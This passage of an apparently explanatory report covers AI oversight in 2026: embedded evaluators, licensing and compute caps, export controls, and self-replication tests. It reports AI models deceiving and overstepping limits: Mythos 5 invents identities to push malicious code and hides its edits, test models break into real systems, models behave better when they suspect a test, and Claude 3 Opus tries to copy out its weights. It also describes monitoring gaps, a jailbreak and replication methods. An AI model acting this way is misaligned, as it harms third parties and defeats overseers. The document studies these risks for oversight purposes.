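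California is trying to create a market of private verifiers. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two laws that the state adopted in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor then asked experts whether the state should also require developers to host a verifier on site, which suggests that SB 813 does not require this.

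The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules, according to Charnock and colleagues. But a company that hires its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. A state could avoid this by assigning auditors from a register like California's and paying them from a levy on all developers.

A bill in the US Senate would give reviewers access to a model 45 days before its release. It had not become law by 18 September 2026, when the Governor of California complained that the federal government had done nothing about the recent AI incidents. Forty-five days is much longer than a 24-hour review and would leave time to read transcripts by hand. It would still be too short to rule out rare failures, since completing three million runs in that time would require about 67,000 a day. Like any rule tied to release, the bill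 could also miss models that staff use before release. A deadline tied to first use by staff would cover models like OpenAI's research model as well.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a labelling flaw that could leave agents' activity unmonitored. METR said some of these would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a tester with only external access to the model would have had little chance of finding them.

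Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a permanent commitment to embedded evaluators in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that these evaluators should verify that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

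The METR team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they may publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. However, the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

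Redaction can remove much of the evidence from a published evaluation. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's word for much of the rest.

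Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

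The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because a bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's March exercise shows that an evaluator without legal powers can still find flaws that a company did not know about and would want to fix. Such an evaluator is less useful when the company has knowingly accepted a danger. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board and, if that fails, to a government body. Only referral to a government body could bring in someone with the power to overrule the company.

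OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

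OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but says these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The fixed term is another drawback because the company knows when the assessors will leave.

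### Models that suspect a test

Any test of behaviour assumes that the model would act the same way outside the test, and this is becoming harder to assume. Many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper accompanying AISI's December 2026 report on its recent testing, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

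The 96% comes from one test of one model, and a model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may dismiss it or behave well anyway. But written remarks can understate how often a model recognises a test. IAPS reports that in earlier AISI testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) but said so more often (in 11% of interactions).

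A model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate how often it cheats by a factor of almost five.

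Anthropic has found similar evidence in its own tests. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, its investigators linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a regulator cannot correct a test result without knowing which way it is biased. Testers could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and publish the difference.

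A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly weaken the statistics. If the model considered whether it was in a test in 96% of the 300 clean runs described earlier, a cautious tester might count only the other 12. The highest failure rate compatible with the result would then rise from 1% to 22%, and the tester would need 7,500 runs to get 300 in which the model showed no suspicion. This reading is pessimistic, because many of the discarded runs probably reflect the model's normal behaviour, but nobody knows how many.

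Bad results lose much less of their value than good ones when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it thought the network was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) argues that misbehaviour should count as well. The paper found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who excuses an attack because the model "thought it was a test" may therefore be wrong to do so.

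Good results are harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested in similar situations. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could produce the same scores. Monitoring during real use can help distinguish them, which is another reason to continue testing after release.

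### When the test itself does harm

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated an incident at AISI itself. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to match what a capable human attacker has. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

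In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another person who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

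The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. This may have encouraged them to look elsewhere, although AISI says that others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. In an earlier AISI test that went wrong in a similar way, a model given an accidentally impossible task tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from an outside service.

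In the accident calculation, such a test is an initiating event with some of the safeguards deliberately removed. Testers would learn less about what the model can do if they left the filters on, so they have to put the protection around the model instead. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made: tightening control of internet access, introducing live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. AISI resumed most of its work around the start of October. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

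Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which dated from January. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests. If regulators require more outside testing and only a few firms can provide it, one firm's mistake could affect several developers at once. A verifier's licence should therefore cover the safety of its test environments as well as its independence.

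## Licensing chips, training runs and releases

An evaluator's warning has legal force only if someone can refuse permission because of it, and licensing gives a government that power. A government could license computing power, a single training run, a developer's internal use of a model, the model's release, or the company as a whole.

### What to license

| Licence on | What it catches | What it misses |
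|---|---|---|
| Chips | Anyone who gathers a lot of computing power, including developers nobody has heard of | What the owner does with the chips |
| Data centres | Large training runs and large groups of agents | Work that a developer splits among small sites |
| Training runs | The biggest new models, before they exist | Small efficient models, and abilities that users add later |
| Internal use | Models that the developer never releases | Stolen weights, and developers who don't declare a model |
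| Public release | Misuse by customers, and the publication of weights | Everything that happens before release |
| The company | Poor security and ignored alarms across all its models | Developers below the size limit |

OpenAI's July incident shows why it matters what a licence covers. A release licence would not have covered the unreleased research model. A licence for the training run would have applied, but officials would have had to decide whether to grant it before anyone knew what the model could do. A licence for internal use would have come at a better time, when outsiders could test the model and ask about the sandbox. A company licence would have let officials act on the agents' message board or the Artifactory crash, if someone had told them.

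Licences for chips and data centres apply to many organisations besides the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had around 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the AI labs of Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. Much of the rest served cloud customers or ran systems that recommend posts and products. An office that closely examined every large cluster would spend most of its time on harmless uses.

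Company licences can cover developers that reveal little about their work. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about a House bill called the FRONTIER Act, gives the example of SSI, a company worth $32 billion with about 320 words on its website. The bill would create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose who owns them. The text published by Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also defines a company's AI development spending to include training, security and evaluation. A spending measure can cover a developer that does a lot of research but never starts a very large training run.

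A combination of these controls is probably best. Registering large clusters takes little effort and helps officials know where to look. The main licensing decision should come before staff first use a model, with a stricter one before anyone publishes its weights, because publication can't be reversed.

### Compute thresholds and Aguirre's caps

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required reports above 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Both thresholds trigger duties but leave the developer free to continue.

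Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants limits on computation that nobody may exceed. The chapter "How to not build AGI" in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a system and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. Governments could adjust both. He aims to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and accepts that dangerous systems could still exist below the caps.

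A system running at the maximum speed reaches the training total in less than four months:

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

In a year it would perform about three times the computation the training cap allows. Whether this breaks the rule depends on the wording. Aguirre's chapter applies the 10²⁷ limit to all the computation behind any output of a model, while Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* apply it to training alone.

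The broader version is stricter on agents. Aguirre would count every earlier computation that could have changed the output, back to the last time a human significantly changed the input. Agents that built on one another's results for months without such a change would reach the limit. If training had already taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would reach it after 58 days at full speed. The agents that shared a message board at OpenAI would probably count as one system, because each could affect what the others did. Under the narrower version, the same group could run at the maximum speed indefinitely.

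Both caps are close to what developers can already do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also found that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute would grow from Grok 4's total to the training cap in about five months.

The running cap equals roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that one site could complete more than 20 such runs each month. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the site could sustain about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 50% above the running cap. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 such runs a month by the end of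 2027, enough to reach the training cap in about a week.

The caps would also need a precise counting rule. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer could halve or double the chip's reported speed by choosing which operations to count. Aguirre wants a standards body to settle such questions first.

### Metered licences built into chips

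A metered licence lets a chip perform a set amount of computation before it needs new permission. The operator requests an allowance from a remote authority, which Aguirre calls the governor. The governor sends a cryptographically signed licence. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops at zero. A cluster running at Aguirre's speed limit would need an allowance of about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP per day. Small allowances give the governor frequent chances to refuse, so a metered licence can also serve as a keep-alive signal.

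Related features would make the meter harder to cheat. A chip could verify its location, or refuse to connect to chips not on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power used to train a model. Without such proof, the meter measures how much work the chips did but not whether that work was training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

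The parts exist, but the complete system is still a proposal. Many phones accept only approved operating systems and become useless if stolen, and manufacturers can already lock or unlock features of data-centre processors remotely. Aguirre says that current AI chips contain the hardware for a first version, which manufacturers could switch on through updates, but that a robust version would need changes to later generations of chips. Older chips would remain in use for years.

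Phones are an encouraging precedent, but they are easier to secure than data centre chips. A thief has one phone and little time, whereas the owner of a data centre has thousands of chips, skilled engineers and as long as they need. Early meters are therefore probably good enough for companies that have a licence to lose, but too weak to rely on against a hostile government, which is a harder problem that international inspection should handle.

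The governor's signing key would also add a common cause of failure. Anyone who stole it could authorise forbidden training on every metered chip, and its destruction could stop lawful work everywhere. OpenAI's agents have already read secrets stored on the company's network, so the key must be stored well away from any developer's systems.

### One application from start to finish

Aguirre sorts systems by three properties: autonomy (acting over many steps without close supervision), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (matching human experts). His appendix sets licensing requirements for each combination. Several of these requirements include a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

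| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing a limited risk of major harm, plus security, controllability and a permanent kill switch |
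| Any, if above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Suppose a developer applies to train a general-purpose agent that will probably be strong in all three.

The **declaration** covers the company's owners, the data centre, the intended uses and the computing power. The new training run will take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An older model, whose training took 10²⁶ FLOP, supplied some of the training data, so under Aguirre's rules the developer declares 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Trial models that staff discarded do not count. The cluster runs at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the job should last 58 days. The data centre separately reports what its chips did, and if it reports a 90-day job, the office has reason to investigate.

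Before training, the office can judge only the developer's plan for protecting the weights, isolating the agents and responding to alarms. It should wait for outside test results before it allows the developer's staff to use the model, and again before it allows release. If it decided everything at the start, it would be relying on the developer's forecast of its own model.

The licence conditions should follow from the evaluators' findings. If they find that the model can break out of a weak sandbox, the licence might forbid internet access, limit the number of agents and require a tested off switch. The office could release the training allowance in weekly portions of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each only if the developer has met the conditions so far. The licence would also have an expiry date.

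**Refusal** is easiest to defend when evidence is missing, for example because the developer skipped a required test. A complete application is much harder to decide. Aguirre asks for a guarantee of limited risk, but even 300 clean test runs are consistent with a 1% failure rate. An office that took "guarantee" literally would refuse every leading agent. Aguirre might accept that, since he hopes companies will not build such systems until they can control them. A government that wants to allow some of them has to state how much risk it will tolerate and for which uses.

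**Revocation** needs a graded set of options between doing nothing and banning the model. The office could order a repair, suspend one ability, restrict the model to approved customers or withdraw it completely. It also needs one procedure for temporary suspensions that take effect at once, and another for final decisions that come with written reasons and a right of appeal. The US government had neither graded options nor such procedures when it acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

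### The June 2026 export controls

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to some frontier models before release. The order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department in effect required a licence for two models.

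Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong misuse safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both models.

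The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

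Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its results are specific enough for others to check. If they are right, the order had little security value, because the same help remained available elsewhere. The government still needed some way to examine the other models if the results are wrong and the ability was dangerous.

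The legal basis was uncertain too. According to Just Security, a 2018 law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence, a power the department has often used for chip sales to China. Rozenshtein says this case was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Customers abroad use Fable 5 remotely while its weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and it is far from clear that such use counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without naming particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone make.

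The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

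The order worked quickly. Anthropic disabled the models within hours, and the public got a better filter less than three weeks later. But nationality was a poor proxy for danger. The order cut off hospitals as well as hackers. It also barred foreign staff at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards, while American staff could still use the models. A narrower power could have required the new filter immediately and left the rest of the service running.

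It also addressed only misuse. Less than four weeks after the controls ended, Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project unprompted during AISI's test. Licensing reviewers responding to a single jailbreak would have had no particular reason to look for such behaviour.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks by four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A licensing office could use a scale like this to decide between a repair order and a suspension. The Amazon technique would apparently have scored low on the first two criteria. It might have scored higher on ease of use, because by Anthropic's description it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Regulators would need to score jailbreaks themselves,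 since a developer would benefit from a low score.

### The Senate draft

Congress could replace such improvised orders with a statutory power to block unsafe models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating one in September 2026, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

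The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Requiring developers to produce the evidence would help because an official who had to prove danger first would depend on information that the developer holds.

The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said that the parties had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants the national laboratories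 to test the most powerful models. On 7 October she published her own framework, which includes a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

The reported draft would be fairer than the June order because it provides for a court challenge. Like any release licence, though, it would not cover models that a company keeps internal. Overriding state laws could also replace working safeguards with a federal power that officials seldom use. Whether the law adds protection depends on details such as whether a block stays in force while a court considers the challenge.

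The FRONTIER Act in the House would instead license independent verification organisations. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary of commerce who would license and oversee these organisations, register developers and receive incident reports. This oversight should make evaluations more reliable.

### Efficiency gains and outdated thresholds

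Critics of compute thresholds argue that each year developers need less computation to reach a given ability. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can fine-tune an existing model, typically using less than 1% of the original training compute, or train a small model on a larger one's outputs. They can also let a model work for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this might reduce the training needed for a given ability from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴. The existing threshold rules impose no duties based on the computation a model uses while running.

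A licence that depends only on a model's total training compute would miss the capability gains described in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026). One technique for combining repeated attempts let Qwen3-4B, a very small model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Users can also add tools that the developer never tested.

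Aguirre's counting rules address part of the objection. He counts fine-tuning and the training of any larger model that supplied the data, so a developer cannot avoid the cap by using a larger model to train a small one. His cap on running models covers large-scale use. But neither rule helps when better methods reduce the computation the whole process needs, and Aguirre says computation might eventually become largely irrelevant as a measure.

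Lowering the cap is hard. Suppose the training computation needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP just keeps it out of reach today. In three years the ability will require only 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap at that level would outlaw new models trained with more than a quarter of Grok 4's computation, and the government would have to decide what to do about larger models already in use.

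Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of the later ones will be far behind the frontier, so an office with a fixed staff would have less and less time for each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that any legal threshold be changeable, and notes that regulators can also base thresholds on revenue or spending. Compute works best as a trigger for review. Tests of ability should then decide how strict the licence is, and officials should also be able to review a small model that performs unexpectedly well.

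### Whether licences protect large firms

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Licensing is especially prone to it because established companies can turn entry requirements into a barrier. If an application cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the costs of a developer spending $1 billion on a model, but 50% to the costs of one spending $20 million. Hiring creates a subtler problem. A licensing office needs people who understand frontier models, so it will often hire them from the companies it licenses and later lose them to the same companies.

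A licensing threshold set near the frontier keeps small firms out of the scheme, so the objection that licensing costs them too much is fairly weak at first. The objection grows stronger if nobody updates the threshold and ordinary developers reach it. Officials could also scale fees to a developer's spending and publish standard tests that a small company can run cheaply.

Companies can also shape the rules before an office exists. In October 2026, Anthropic reportedly gave US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. Critics said the bill allowed technology firms to dictate how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). A strict imminence test protects companies from arbitrary orders like the one in June. But it might also have forced the government to wait on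 4 July, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had administrator rights over Artifactory, because few officials could have shown that a catastrophe was imminent.

The June case also raises the danger that a government could use licences to reward friends and punish critics. Rozenshtein notes that the US government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Published criteria, written reasons and appeals help guard against both favouritism and capture. Outside review of AI auditors would also help, such as the FRONTIER Act's annual report from Congress's audit office on whether they remain independent of the industry.

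Licensing would still be exposed to politics. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep the scheme narrow and to put testing and licensing in separate bodies. It is a weaker reason to reject licensing altogether, because without licences the largest firms decide for themselves what is safe.

### Models whose weights are already public

A government can revoke a company's licence, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The think tank R Street argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, and files that anyone can copy have none. When defenders at Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July, no filter got in their way, but an attacker could have used the same model just as freely.

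Goemans and colleagues explain that running open models for longer also weakens controls on closed models. Those controls depend on the best closed models staying ahead of open ones, and the extra computation can narrow the gap. A criminal turned away by a licensed company may get similar help from an open model by paying for more computation.

Licensing can still help both before and after a model's weights are published. Before publication, an office can require tests in which evaluators remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, since some users will do the same. After publication, it can license the machines that run the model. Tens of thousands of agents need a large cluster even if their weights are public, and the operator of a metered data centre or a cloud company that checks its customers could refuse to host them.

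Neither control covers small-scale misuse if the weights come from a country without a licensing scheme. Aguirre would require remote permission for clusters of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second or more, which is about 1,000 H100s. A criminal group with 100 H100s would have a tenth of that capacity, and its victims would have to rely on their own defences.

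## Preventing a model from copying itself

A licence gives officials power over a model only while they know where it is running. They would lose track of it if it replicated autonomously, meaning that it spread to new machines without help. Ordinary copying is harmless by comparison because a company's staff decide where the copies run and can stop them, even when the company runs thousands of copies of a popular model and starts more as demand rises.

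### What a model needs in order to spread

UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, covers four abilities that a model would need. Each gives defenders a place to intervene.

| Condition | What can block it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Secure storage, caps on outbound data | Anyone can download open weights |
| Somewhere to run | Identity checks on cloud customers, better-secured devices | A hijacked machine needs no account |
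| Money or stolen resources | Payment checks, fraud controls | One successful fraud can pay for many copies |
| Persistence | Network monitoring, clean-up by the machines' owners | Few people monitor their household devices |

To spread, a model must try to copy itself as well as be able to succeed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions. It cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after being trained on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training.

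A model might also copy itself to do its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents in two such situations. In one, the agent must keep a service running smoothly as demand changes. In the other, an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's services. Extra copies would help in both, so the agent could have a reason to copy itself without any wish to survive.

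Once a copy runs on someone else's machine, most of the other layers stop working on it. The developer can't switch it off, update it, filter its output or read its reasoning. Revoking the licence affects only the copies the developer still controls. Whoever controls the new copy can remove its safety training, which makes earlier test results a poor guide to its behaviour. Responders also have to find every copy, because any they miss could copy itself again.

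Copies inside the developer's own data centre are a danger too. In early 2026, METR studied such "rogue deployments", in which agents run on a company's machines without permission, and found that models could plausibly start small ones. According to Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expected these deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". The podcaster Robert Wiblin says models have a simple motive, because training rewards them for solving problems by any means available and more computing power helps. Controls at the edge of the network cannot stop copying inside it, so a developer also needs an up-to-date record of what each of its chips is running and who approved it.

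### How well models can copy themselves

METR published some of the earliest tests in 2023, with four simple agents and 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password on a computer to a targeted phishing attack. The agents managed only the easiest tasks.

RepliBench was larger, with 20 families of tasks. Air and colleagues report that the best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of them when it had ten attempts at each task. The tests cover the separate skills and not the whole sequence. AISI argues that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but does not claim that a model that passes them all can.

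Models' success rates on UK AISI's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. It found that models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, then tested the whole sequence. An agent had to break into a server with a planted flaw and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both models got into the server and found the files to copy in 35 of 36 of these runs, so almost all the improvement came in the later steps, where AISI had found models weakest.

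The Claude models were copying the weights of Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, because they had no access to their own. The smaller open model Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

The targets were easy because they had no defences beyond the flawed application and the agent knew their addresses. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, but refusals lowered its overall success rate to 15% (12 of 82 runs). But a low success rate is less reassuring when an agent can keep trying. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, there is a better than even chance that at least one of 12 attempts will succeed.

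Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested small models on much cheaper hardware, household devices such as Android TV boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the team also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each, and that the model worked, but slowly.

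In a simulated network of eight such devices, the much larger GLM-5.2 reached every machine in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and left the target machines without passwords. Nolan quotes him as writing that "the experiment was engineered to succeed." He is right that the experiment does not show a model spreading outside a test. Palisade's agents had to break into their target machines, but those machines had expensive chips and planted flaws. Neither experiment shows a model finding and taking over defended machines on the open internet, which Air and colleagues consider the likely bottleneck.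 Together, though, the experiments suggest that the copying itself is no longer much of an obstacle.

### Keeping the weights in

A developer can make weights hard to steal by encrypting them, requiring two people to approve any export, and keeping them off the networks that agents use. It can also limit how fast data leaves the building. The size of frontier models makes this cap useful:

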